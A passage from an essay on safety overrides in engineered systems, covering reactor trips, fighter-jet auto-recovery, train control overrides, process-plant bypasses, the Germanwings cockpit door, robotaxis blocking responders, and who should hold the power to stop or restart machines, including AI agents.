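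Operators keep the power to start protective actions themselves. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days because worn circuit breakers did not open, as NRC's *Issue 75* recounts. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. Plants can therefore let anyone in the control room start a protective action at once but require a check before anyone cancels one. This suits a reactor, where a needless shutdown is usually much less harmful than a missed one, but it would suit an aircraft in flight much less well.

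### A pilot who cannot respond

The US Air Force took a different approach with its F-16 fighters, whose safety system takes over the controls but lets the pilot override it. Pilots can fly into the ground because they black out in a tight turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes, in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft, account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

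The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In an undated account from about 2019, Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who had lost consciousness and came round during the manoeuvre. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from such collisions. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

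An automatic system intervenes needlessly less often if it waits until the last instant. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres a second and a pilot needs three seconds to respond to a warning. The warning would have to come 600 metres higher than an automatic pull-up, and a pilot who flies low on purpose would hear it constantly. An automatic manoeuvre can wait until the pilot has almost certainly missed the chance to recover. Air Combat Command describes it as a design requirement that the system activate only when it must to prevent a collision.

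Letting pilots override the system probably causes few deaths, because the pilots who most need it are either unconscious and unable to override it, or distracted and without a reason to. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators were awake and attentive but mistaken. Soft protection works almost as well as hard protection against a lapse, but much less well against a mistaken belief. A disoriented pilot falls somewhere between the two and might fight a correct manoeuvre. The published record of aircraft saved doesn't show how often this happens, because it leaves out crashes in which a pilot overrode the system and pull-ups that nobody needed.

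### Lipták and the engineers who answered him

Béla Lipták, an automation consultant who edited a standard handbook for instrument engineers for about 50 years, argues for hard protection throughout industry. In *What Is the Proper Role of Automation?*, a 2014 column in the trade magazine Control, he calls it "overrule safety control". A layer of automation, separate from everything else, would enforce a "red line" that neither the operator nor the autopilot may cross. One of his examples is a lock that keeps the doors of a moving vehicle closed.

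He had studied seven major accidents. He attributed one to bad design, one to an operator who did nothing because he relied too much on automation, and five to people running a process by hand without such a layer. He also argued that the layer could not make matters worse, because if it failed, the operator and the autopilot would carry on as though it did not exist.

That is true only if the layer fails by doing nothing. It can also act when it should not, as MCAS did, and then neither the operator nor the autopilot can stop it. A separate layer protects against a false reading only if its own sensors are reliable, and Lipták does ask for better sensors.

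Jake Brodsky, who had worked at a water utility for more than 28 years, worried about complexity and lost skill. His utility had automated the cleaning of its filters in the 1980s, so that an operator only had to push a button. Within a few years most of the operators had forgotten how the process worked. The senior staff who did understand it made the system more and more elaborate, then retired or moved on, and those who remained were afraid to upgrade it. A hard protection can end up the same way, with people afraid to change a limit because nobody remembers the reason for it.

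Martel (2014), in *Reader Feedback*, thought Lipták had misread the accidents. In his view, the root cause of many of them was wrong or inconsistent sensor data, which misled both the computer and the operator. He added that many processes have no safe way to fail, that digital controllers can fail unpredictably, and that trusting the machine means trusting the person who programmed it. He would not let such a system overrule an operator.

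Martel's last point applies to both sides, because an operator also relies on instruments and procedures that other people designed. The programmer has more time to think and can ask colleagues to check the work, but the operator can see what is happening. A hard limit is therefore safest where the programmer needs to know little about the particular case. An engineer can decide years in advance that nobody should open a reactor's lid while the vessel is under pressure, but deciding how much cooling water every future accident will need is much harder.

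Harold Wade, another reader, asked where to draw the line, since designers can't foresee every abnormal situation. In Control's *When to Trust the Operators*, Lipták partly changed his position and agreed that nothing should interfere with an operator's response to unforeseen events. He compared safety automation to an airbag, which responds to a known kind of disaster and which nobody can turn off. He also asked what should happen if the operator is asleep, foolish or a terrorist.

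This exchange narrows the disagreement, since Lipták and Wade would both leave people free to deal with the unexpected. But the machine has to distinguish unexpected events from known ones, and a stuck sensor may make an unforeseen accident look exactly like a known disaster. An airbag is also an easy case, because it acts once, for a fraction of a second, and does not take control of the car. A speed limiter or an automatic shutdown restricts the operator for much longer.

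### Danger to other people

Some refusals by autonomous robots and software agents protect the person giving the command, while others protect someone else. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to determine which refusals the user may overrule.

| Reason for refusing | May the user overrule it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | The robot's battery is empty |
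| Danger to the user | Yes | A user accepts a risk to herself |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No | Workers are standing near an industrial robot |
| Damage to the machine | In an emergency | A passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A passenger wants an illegal U-turn |
| Inefficiency | In an emergency | Another robot is due to clean up the spill later |

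The user would have to show that she has the authority to overrule the refusal and accept liability for the result. Slavkovik and colleagues do not extend this option to cases that endanger others, because a nearby worker cannot consent to the risk in the way an operator can. This is a good reason, since liability may compensate an injured worker but does not give the worker a say in whether to take the risk.

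The categories are harder to apply than the table suggests. In one of the paper's examples of a user accepting a risk, a surgeon wants a medical robot to take a dangerous approach, but the patient bears that risk. In another example, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The paper treats this as an ethical refusal, which the user may overrule, although the victims have not consented either. An illegal U-turn can also endanger other drivers. If the point is to protect people who have no say, the rule should depend on who would suffer the harm, whether it is physical or financial.

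A person also can't consent to a risk she doesn't know about. In another example, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to cross on a green light while a driver is running the red. The table would let her accept this danger because it is mainly to herself, yet the paper places the case among those in which the human should have no choice. Giving her no choice is better here, because she doesn't know about the car. If the dog could tell her, she would probably wait.

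A total ban on overriding refusals that protect others would go too far, because a refusal can also hurt them. If a factory robot has pinned a worker against a fence, its safety system may refuse to move the arm because it detects someone inside the enclosure. That refusal is meant to protect the worker but keeps him trapped, so someone has to be able to override it. Similarly, a stopped robotaxi that will not cross a pavement full of pedestrians may be blocking an ambulance with a patient inside, so staying still also puts someone at risk.

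The rule also needs a risk threshold, because almost every car journey slightly endangers other people. And the machine may be wrong about the danger, for example when it mistakes a plastic bag for a child.

A narrower version of the rule survives these objections. A user should not be able to impose a serious risk on other people for her own benefit, even if she accepts the blame. A person who acts for those at risk, and who can see what the machine has missed, may still have good reason to overrule it. The table by Slavkovik and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers only what the user may do. They leave open whether humans in general should keep the power to overrule a machine's assessment of safety.

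### Who is locked out, and for how long

Most of these disputes become easier to resolve once the limits on a hard protection are explicit. It denies the override only to the person at the controls, and usually only temporarily. The nuclear rules let an operator reset a protective action once it has finished, and in the lane-changing model the car ignores the driver's steering only for a while. *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (Atkins, 2009) proposes a general rule of this kind for aircraft and cars, in which the human remains the ultimate authority until there is a "grave risk" and the automation then takes control only to restore a safe state.

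Some human can therefore have the last word even over a safety system that operators cannot override. A plant can prevent its operators from overriding a trip for half an hour and still let its engineers change the trip limit the next morning.

The worst-case calculation that limits a machine's authority can also limit how long people are locked out of overriding it, because if the machine intervenes wrongly, the harm has to stay tolerable until people have undone the intervention.

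Suppose that emergency cooling that starts for no reason costs a plant $40,000 an hour, that the company can tolerate a loss of $100,000, and that staff need half an hour to confirm the mistake and reset the system. The company can tolerate two and a half hours of unnecessary cooling, so the lockout could last up to two hours, which leaves half an hour for the reset. A lockout in a car has to be much shorter. At 30 metres a second, a car that ignores the driver's steering for two seconds travels 60 metres, which is too far if a stationary lorry is 50 metres ahead. A designer who cannot rule out that situation should shorten the lockout or make it soft.

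But time alone may not correct the mistake. The relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that supervisors and engineers also struggled to work out what was happening. A 30-minute lockout might only have delayed the error. A better rule would have let the operators reduce the flow only when pressure and temperature readings together showed that the core was safely covered, and let someone outside the control room release the pumps if those instruments failed.

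When an intervention lasts two seconds, no one else has time to step in. People therefore have to control emergency braking or a fighter's automatic pull-up before and after the event. Engineers do this beforehand by setting the threshold, and whoever can withdraw the system does it afterward if the system acts wrongly too often.

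## Who should hold the power to override?

A hard protection locks out the person at the controls, so someone else must be able to correct the machine when it is wrong. Correcting it can mean stopping a process the machine has allowed to run or releasing one it has halted. These two jobs may call for different people.

### Perez's four questions

Perez breaks down any arrangement for stopping a machine into four questions. In one of his imagined test cases, an AI agent controlling a kitchen oven lets it overheat while only a child is home.

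He calls the first "technical affordances": what people can stop, from where, how quickly and with what side effects. The child could cut the power if the oven had a switch within reach, but not if the only control were an app. "Interruption authority" is the right to order a stop, even if someone objects. The child has no account, so the system won't accept her commands. "Epistemic triggers" are the evidence that justifies a stop. Smoke would be enough, but an oven running slightly hot might not be. "Epistemic standing" concerns whose knowledge counts. The child can see the smoke, but a remote helpdesk might trust only the oven's thermometer.

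Perez's answers for three older technologies differ:

| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can technically be done? | Stop at once, usually safely | Shut down in stages | Stop a train and warn the others |
| Who has authority? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it |
| What evidence suffices? | A visible danger | A reading beyond a preset limit | Whatever the rulebook lists for each role |
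| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Certified experts' and regulators' | Passengers' and staff's |

An override arrangement can fail on any one of the four. Perez had two language models code reports of harm involving AI, and in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone could often have intervened, but nobody had clear authority to do so. In cases involving vehicles and robots, the technical means to intervene were mostly missing. These results depend on the quality of the incident reports, but they suggest that some cases would benefit from a new technical way to stop the system and others from a new legal power to do so.

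### Seven candidates

A good holder of the override power knows the situation, can act in time, has nothing to gain from a wrong decision and is accountable for the decision, but no candidate is strong on all four criteria.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the situation | Time to act | Interest in the outcome | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sees the process, but may misread it | Seconds | Often wants to finish the job | Easy to blame, sometimes unfairly |
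| Supervisor | Knows the wider plan, less about the readings | Minutes | Usually answers for output | Clear, within the company |
| Independent safety officer | Knows the hazards and the rules | Minutes to hours | Gains little from a restart | Clear, if decisions are on record |
| Maker | Knows the design and its past faults | Seconds if staff are on call, otherwise days | Wants to protect sales and reputation | Legal liability |
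| Emergency responders | See the scene, but may not know the machine | Minutes, once they arrive | Want to protect the public | To a public service |
| People at risk | Often notice the danger first | Seconds, if a control is within reach | Strongly prefer safety | Hard to trace |
| Public authority | Can compare many incidents | Days or longer | Represents the public, under political pressure | Courts can review it |

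The operator can usually override the system fastest but does not always do so. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing if the approach becomes unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. They already have the controls, the training and a clear rule, so more authority would not help. A supervisor is not obviously a better choice, because someone who is responsible for output has the same reason to carry on and sees less of the process.

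A safety officer who does not report to the production manager is better placed to approve a restart. The officer may be too cautious, however, because they may be blamed for an accident but lose nothing when a plant stands idle. A company can counter this by requiring the officer to explain any refusal within a fixed time and by letting the plant's managers appeal to someone senior.

The manufacturer often understands a fault best but also has the most to lose by admitting it. Boeing knew more about MCAS than any pilot did, but governments grounded the 737 MAX. China acted on 11 March 2019, European regulators on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. A public authority acts too slowly to save an aircraft already in trouble, but it can take every machine with the same fault out of service.

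Such an order can be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban, partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second ban that had the same effect. Governments have also begun to use emergency powers over AI models, as the United States did in June 2026.

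The people at risk may know something that nobody with authority knows. US federal law lets workers refuse a task that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, but leaves emergency shutdown to qualified operators. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, by letting any refinery employee recommend a shutdown and giving the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. This suits a plant that is dangerous to stop abruptly, but a worker who notices a leak still depends on the operator to order the shutdown.

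### Anyone may stop, few may restart

Where stopping is safe, it works better to let many people stop a machine and only a few restart it. Either action takes only one person, so adding people makes both a needed stop and a premature restart more likely. Suppose ten people can see a danger and each independently has a 30% chance of pressing the stop button. The chance that at least one of them presses it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Now suppose that any of the ten can also restart the machine, and that each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the danger has passed. The chance that at least one of them restarts it too early is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

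The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules followed this pattern. Drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others who worked near the line carried small explosive charges that warned trains to stop. A driver who heard one go off had to stop, no matter who had placed it, and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal, so a breakdown in communication could not count as permission to go.

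Aviation regulators are similarly strict about restarting. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two incidents with its lithium-ion batteries. Airlines could fly it again only after modifying the battery system by an approved method. The order set no return date and did not require the accident investigation to finish first. The 737 MAX order worked the same way. Regulators wanted evidence that the danger had been removed, and a full explanation of the crashes would not have been enough.

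Whoever releases a stopped machine has to check for new hazards as well as the original alarm. For instance, a worker may have climbed inside after the stop to clear a blockage, and restarting the machine could injure them. The person who pressed the stop button may not know about this, and may have left.

A stop control that anyone can use is also open to misuse. The train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Delays of that length are worth accepting for a control that can save a life. The same access would be unwise in a chemical plant, where a prank could release toxic gas.

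### The button nobody pressed

In a fatal accident in February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, shortly before five in the morning. Anyone there could have used the marked stop button. About 12 people walked past before someone called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after he fell, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, Perez writes.

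All four of Perez's questions had good answers here. The escalator could stop at once, anyone was allowed to stop it, the danger was visible, and recognising it took no expertise. If each of 12 passers-by had independently had even a 30% chance of pressing the button, there would have been only a 1.4% chance that nobody pressed it. But their failures were probably not independent, as they may all have overlooked the same sign or thought he was drunk or asleep.

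General indifference is a weak explanation, because research cited by Perez found that at least one bystander intervenes in nine out of ten public conflicts. The two people who pulled at McCluskey also tried to help, which suggests that they did not think of the button. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that the transit authority afterwards said anyone may press it. In the July accident on the same escalator, the rider ahead pressed the button and the woman escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). This rescue is encouraging, but it can't establish on its own that the campaign worked.

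Allowing everyone to stop a machine doesn't make any particular person responsible for stopping it. A stop button that anyone can press therefore needs a backup, such as a sensor that detects trapped clothing or an employee whose job is to watch the cameras.

People also need to know that their alarm has reached someone. At Clapham Common in London in May 2023, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers climbed out of a train that had stopped partly inside a tunnel. Investigators thought the Underground might have failed to apply the lessons of an incident at Holland Park ten years earlier, where passengers saw no response to their alarm.

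### A door that one person could keep shut

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. The captain was in command of the aircraft and knew that something was wrong, but he had no technical means of getting through the door.

BEA, the French air accident investigator, describes how the lock worked:

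1. A crew member outside entered a code on a keypad, and a buzzer sounded in the cockpit for one second. The pilots could look at a camera image and hold a switch at "unlock" to open the door. If they did nothing, it stayed locked.
2. If the pilots might be unconscious, the crew member could enter an emergency code instead. The buzzer then sounded for 15 seconds, and if nobody responded, the door unlocked for five seconds.
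3. At any time, someone in the cockpit could move the switch to "lock". This cancelled the request and disabled the keypad for five minutes. Moving the switch to "lock" again started another five minutes.

Regulators had required stronger cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the worst case they had in mind was a hijacker trying to get in. The denial function in the third step matters because a hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal the code, as Euronews (2015) mentions. The emergency code was meant for when both pilots had collapsed. BEA found that the rule-makers had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit.

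One earlier warning came in November 2013, on a flight by the Mozambican airline LAM. The captain was alone in the cockpit when someone selected altitudes that took the aircraft down to the ground. The voice recorder picked up repeated knocking from people trying to get in. The crash killed 33 people.

The co-pilot could keep the cockpit door locked for the rest of the flight. According to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24, and 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The buzzer sounded at 9:34:31, and the aircraft hit the ground at 9:41:06. Pressing "lock" once could deny entry for five of those last 6 minutes and 35 seconds, and a second press would cover the rest. Like the original MCAS, the denial function limited each use but not the total.

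Always letting the person outside the cockpit override the lock would create a different danger. On a JetBlue flight in March 2012, a captain who had become severely disturbed left the cockpit and tried to enter his code to get back in. Passengers restrained him. A code that the first officer could not refuse might have let him return to the controls.

BEA considered several new designs, including fingerprint readers, a key for the departing pilot to carry, and a reinforced door behind the toilet so that pilots could use it without leaving the secure area. The first two would also have let the JetBlue captain into the cockpit. BEA recommended no change to the doors, because it judged hijacking a greater threat than a pilot's suicide and thought the alternatives either weakened security or added cost for little benefit.

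The changes after the crash mostly concerned people. Three days later the European regulator, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or find an equivalent safeguard. Some airlines already did this, but Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, did not. When a pilot steps out, a flight attendant takes their place and can immediately cancel the lock on the door. Both people inside must therefore agree to keep the door shut, an idea related to sharing a key among several people.

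A second person is only a partial safeguard, since pilots deliberately crashed aircraft in 1982 and 1994 with a colleague beside them. Having one there also puts one more person within reach of the controls. An EASA task force knew of no incidents caused by the practice and recommended keeping it, with a review after a year. German pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested abolishing it. BEA's recommendations mainly concerned pilots' mental health, including closer follow-up of those with a psychiatric history and protection against the financial loss that discourages pilots from reporting an illness.

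### Firefighters and driverless cars

A halted robotaxi can block first responders. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers it had found a clear pattern of such interference.

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, took effect that same month. Responders must be able to reach a driverless car's remote operator through a dedicated phone line or a voice device on the car, and the operator must answer within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the responder directs or let the responder move it. If the car has an on-board override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. Heavy commercial trucks are exempt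 from the requirements for a voice device and on-board access.

Officials can also tell a company to keep its cars away from an emergency. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that this deadline applies to issuing the direction, so some cars may still be there after two minutes. The company can lose its permit if its cars break the restriction, under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

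This arrangement makes sense because the firefighter can see the hose in the road or the person under the wheels, and the remote operator knows how to move the car. The weak point is the connection between them. Thirty seconds is only the time to get an answer, and clearing the road takes longer. An outage that strands hundreds of cars could also overwhelm the operators. An on-board override avoids the wait for an operator, but the section requires access to an override only in cars that already have one.

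A second law, SB 1246, will add to these duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Companies will have to provide "local incident technicians" who can help at the scene. A version before the California State Assembly in June would have required every driverless commercial car to have an on-board override that technicians, responders and tow operators could use. According to a summary of the bill published by CalMatters, cars without manual controls would instead need remote staff who could put them in neutral so that responders could push them aside.

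Companies will also face local penalties when their cars block responders for more than 30 minutes. The penalties should discourage long obstructions, but they do little for a patient who needs an ambulance within ten minutes.

### Rules for choosing the holder

Nobody should both benefit from a release and be the only person who authorises it. In the earlier example, continuing has a 0.6 chance of gaining 10 and a 0.4 chance of losing 20, an average of −2. A manager who receives the whole gain but bears only a quarter of the loss would average 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = +4, and would restart a process that should stay shut down. In the data centre with the job monitor, the owner of a parked job should therefore be able to present evidence but not release the job.

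This rule should not apply to stopping a system that can be stopped safely. If a rider's sleeve is caught in an escalator, her interest in stopping it is a good reason to let her press the stop button.

At least one holder must also be able to act within the time that the process allows:

time to reach the holder + time to judge + time to act < time until serious harm

If a reactor has four hours of emergency cooling, a safety officer who takes an hour to reach, two hours to judge the situation and half an hour to act is fast enough. If that officer can be reached on only 90% of nights, adding a second, equally reachable officer raises the chance of reaching at least one to 99%, provided that the same storm or telephone fault does not cut off both. Whoever holds the override also needs working controls, which the locked-out captain lacked.

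Finally, the holder needs enough information to judge. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned the control room of high pressure. Staff blamed a familiar problem, liquid in the vent pipes that they believed was mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The staff had the power to act, but they could not tell from the pressure reading alone which problem they had. Anyone who decides whether to lift a halt should see the raw readings, the reason for the halt, what has changed since, and some evidence that can separate the likely explanations.

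These requirements can conflict. At three in the morning, the only person within reach may be the operator, who knows the reactor best but badly wants to save the batch. She can safely be allowed to stop the reactor on her own. For a restart, the designer could limit her to reversible steps, such as stirring the mixture and holding it at a safe temperature, until the safety officer has seen the readings. The company would have to accept losing a batch that spoils during the wait. If waiting would endanger people, the plant needs a second qualified person on every night shift.

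## How can an override be kept from becoming the new danger?

Anyone who holds an override can use it at the wrong moment and remove the protection that would have contained their mistake. Designers can limit an override the way they limit a machine's authority, by restricting it until the worst misuse, accidental or deliberate, would do only tolerable harm.

NASA requires that the crew of a crewed spacecraft be able to override automation manually, including an automatic abort, when the switch to manual control will not itself cause a catastrophe.

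Overriding a safety system that has just reported danger is riskier than bypassing it during a quiet period. Suppose a plant needs a certain trip once in ten years, on average. If engineers bypass it for eight hours of maintenance, the chance of the danger arising in that time is about 1 in 11,000. If an operator overrides the same trip after it has acted, the chance that the danger is real is 1 in 10, even if nine out of ten activations are false.

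### How a train passes a stop point

The European Train Control System (ETCS) has an override with unusually clear limits. An onboard computer tracks how far the train may go. If the train passes that point, the computer applies the emergency brakes, and the driver cannot release them until the train has stopped. The European Union's railway agency calls this a trip (ERA, 2022). Sometimes a train has to pass that point anyway, for example because a faulty detector shows an empty track as occupied.

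The override lets the train pass without a trip, within limits on speed, distance and time. The manager of each network sets these limits to suit its lines, according to the *National Values Standard* from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body. DB Netz's *Übersicht der nationalen Werte für ETCS* (2022) lists the German values, and *Signaleringsprinciper. Nationella värden ERTMS* (2015) lists the Swedish ones. Level 1 and Level 2 are versions of ETCS, and Level 2 trains receive their permissions by radio.

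| Limit | Germany, Level 2 | Germany, Level 1 | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed at which the driver can start the override | 40 km/h | 20 km/h | Standstill |
| Speed cap while it is active | 40 km/h | 20 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Distance | 400 m | 400 m | 100 m |
| Time | 255 seconds | 255 seconds | 60 seconds |

ERA's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)*, a chapter of its drivers' handbook, sets out the procedure. On a German Level 2 line, it might go like this:

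1. A train stops 50 metres before a stop point, and no permission to continue arrives. The driver calls the signaller, who controls traffic on the line.
2. The signaller checks that the route is safe to use and looks for speed restrictions, then issues a formal instruction to pass that stop point.
3. The driver checks the speed limit and presses two buttons in turn. The computer accepts the command only if the train is slow enough and its data are complete. A symbol then shows that the override is active.
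4. The train moves off at no more than 40 km/h. The override ends when the train passes the stop point. It would end earlier if the train used up the distance or time, or if equipment beside the track sent an order to stop.
5. The train continues in a mode called Staff Responsible, still at no more than 40 km/h. The driver has to watch the track and be ready to stop, unless the signaller has established that it is clear. Closer supervision resumes when the computer receives a new permission to proceed.

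The distance and time limits cover different mistakes. A train at 40 km/h travels 400 metres in 36 seconds, so it reaches the distance limit long before the 255-second time limit. The time limit matters if the driver starts the override and then waits, because the situation on the track may have changed by the time the train moves. After 255 seconds, the driver has to activate the override again.

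The speed cap does the most to limit the harm. A train that slows by 0.8 metres per second each second needs about 77 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but more than 1,200 metres from 160 km/h. If it hits something at 40 km/h without braking, it has one-sixteenth of the energy it would have at 160 km/h.

These limits still apply if the driver is wrong to use the override. ERA forbids drivers to use it without the signaller's instruction, but its list of conditions for enabling the button does not include that instruction. A driver who misheard the signaller could therefore press the button and enter an occupied section. The train might hit another train, but the cap would limit its speed.

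Once the override has ended, a German train in Staff Responsible mode has a speed cap but no technical distance limit. Sweden sets a limit of 10 kilometres in that mode, but the computer restarts the measurement if a driver already in the mode uses the override again. The original MCAS also had a limit that could reset. On the railway, the remaining protection is largely procedural, since the driver must stop at the next stop marker unless the signaller has given permission to pass it.

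### Bypasses in process plants

Chemical plants often need to switch off a protection for longer than trains do, for instance to test or replace a sensor. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, lets a plant keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough. It also requires each bypass to be authorised and logged. HSE asks sites for procedures on who may authorise an override, how to secure, record, monitor and review it, and how to reset the protection afterwards.

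The usual substitute for a bypassed trip is a person who watches a gauge and stands ready to close a valve. This is much weaker protection. If the trip fails 1 time in 100 and the person fails 1 time in 10, the figure HSE uses for a well-designed system, a dangerous condition is ten times as likely to go uncorrected during the bypass. Running the plant at lower pressure or keeping people out of the area can offset some of the added risk.

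A time limit on an override protects against someone forgetting to remove it. If the maintenance crew in the earlier example goes home and nobody restores the trip for 30 days, the chance that the danger occurs during the bypass rises from about 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 120. Bentley's *Safety overridable*, the documentation for a plant-management program, includes a recommended maximum duration for an override, after which the user typically needs an extension.

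Restoring the protection automatically would be safer than relying on a reminder, but it can cause an unnecessary shutdown. If the technician still has the sensor disconnected when the bypass expires, the missing signal may trigger the trip and shut the plant down. An alarm half an hour before the bypass expires would give the staff time to finish or ask for an extension. Where a sudden shutdown is dangerous, someone should have to confirm that the sensor is working before the protection returns.

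The number of protections bypassed at once also matters. Suppose two independent protections guard against the same danger and each fails 1 time in 100. Both will fail together about 1 time in 10,000. Bypassing one raises the failure rate to 1 in 100, and bypassing both leaves no protection. Each bypass might look reasonable to the person who approved it, especially if different people approved the two. *Operator Messages*, part of the manual for a plant safety system called Safeguard, describes a setting that caps how many overrides can be active at once. Such a cap is crude, because two bypasses at opposite ends of a site may be harmless, but it is easy to enforce.

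A stated reason, a record and a later review are slower safeguards. The next shift can use the reason to judge whether the bypass is still needed, and everyone else can see from the record that the protection is off. A review can show that operators have overridden the same trip 40 times in a year, which usually means the trip limit is wrong or the operators have stopped taking the trip seriously.

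These three requirements reduce how often people use an override, but they don't limit the harm from a single use. A saboteur can type a false reason, and a review takes place after the explosion. A worst-case analysis should therefore count only the limits that hold while the override is active: how much it covers, how long it lasts and which other protections remain.

### The wrong reactor at Illiopolis

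On 23 April 2004, an explosion at a Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and injured three, according to *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), a report by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. The factory made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical.

An operator meant to drain a reactor he had just washed out but went to another one, which was running. An interlock held its bottom valve shut because the vessel was under pressure. EHS Today's *CSB*, an article on the investigation, reports that he connected an air hose to override the interlock without asking why the valve would not open. The contents poured out and ignited, and the fires burned for several days.

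The interlock had correctly detected the operator's mistake. But he believed the reactor was empty, so when the valve did not open, it seemed broken to him. As at Three Mile Island, requiring extra effort to override the system would have done little to stop someone with such a belief.

The factory kept the hose for emergencies. A newsletter article on the accident, Before Human Error's *everyone said human error*, says that workers needed a supervisor's spoken permission to use it, but that nothing physical stopped a worker who did not ask. The train override similarly depends on spoken permission, but the speed cap limits what happens if the driver skips that step. At Illiopolis, nothing limited the release once the valve was open.

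The company had two warnings. In 2003, an operator at its plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, opened the bottom valve of the wrong reactor and released 8,000 pounds (3,600 kg) of vinyl chloride. CSB found that the company made some improvements there but decided that the Illiopolis plant did not need them because its valve controls were different. In February 2004, an operator at Illiopolis bypassed the interlock on a bottom valve and released a significant amount of vinyl chloride. The company then concluded that the interlock needed more controls, but it had not acted by the time of the fatal explosion two months later.

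According to the newsletter, Baton Rouge put locks on its drain valves. A similar lock at Illiopolis could have prevented the release onto the floor while still letting workers use the hose to move a reactor's contents into another vessel. The lock would have limited what the override could do while keeping it available for an emergency.

The February incident also shows that a review needs an interim step. A permanent fix may take months to design, but a manager can lock up a hose the same afternoon and give the shift supervisor the key. This would make the hose slower to reach in an emergency, so the company would have to weigh a short delay against the risk of repeating a mistake it had already seen twice.

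Workers have continued to defeat interlocks since then. *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (CSB, 2022), a report on a 2018 fire in Texas, lists "Safety Interlock Disabling" among the safety issues.

### The wrong drug at Vanderbilt

Many hospitals keep drugs in computerised cabinets. Normally a nurse selects a patient and sees only the drugs that a doctor has ordered and a pharmacist has checked. An override lets the nurse take other drugs, because a patient in an emergency cannot always wait for the pharmacist's check.

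In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center went to get Versed, a sedative, for a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. She typed "VE" into the drug cabinet and found nothing, because it listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She switched to the override, typed the same two letters and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The patient died. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide.

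The nurse missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap. She also said overrides were part of everyday work at the time, when the hospital was having trouble with its new records system. If nurses have to override the cabinet to get a routine bag of fluid, the override screen no longer signals anything unusual.

The nurse needed one sedative for one patient, but the cabinet's override gave her access to a much broader list of drugs, including one that could kill within minutes. Medication-safety specialists have since recommended that cabinets require at least the first five letters of a drug's name during an override. This would have blocked the mistake, because "Verse" does not match "vecuronium", and it would have delayed a hurried nurse by about a second. Hospitals can also leave paralysing drugs off the override list and keep them in separate kits for the teams that use them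 in emergencies.

### How often people override, and how often they are right

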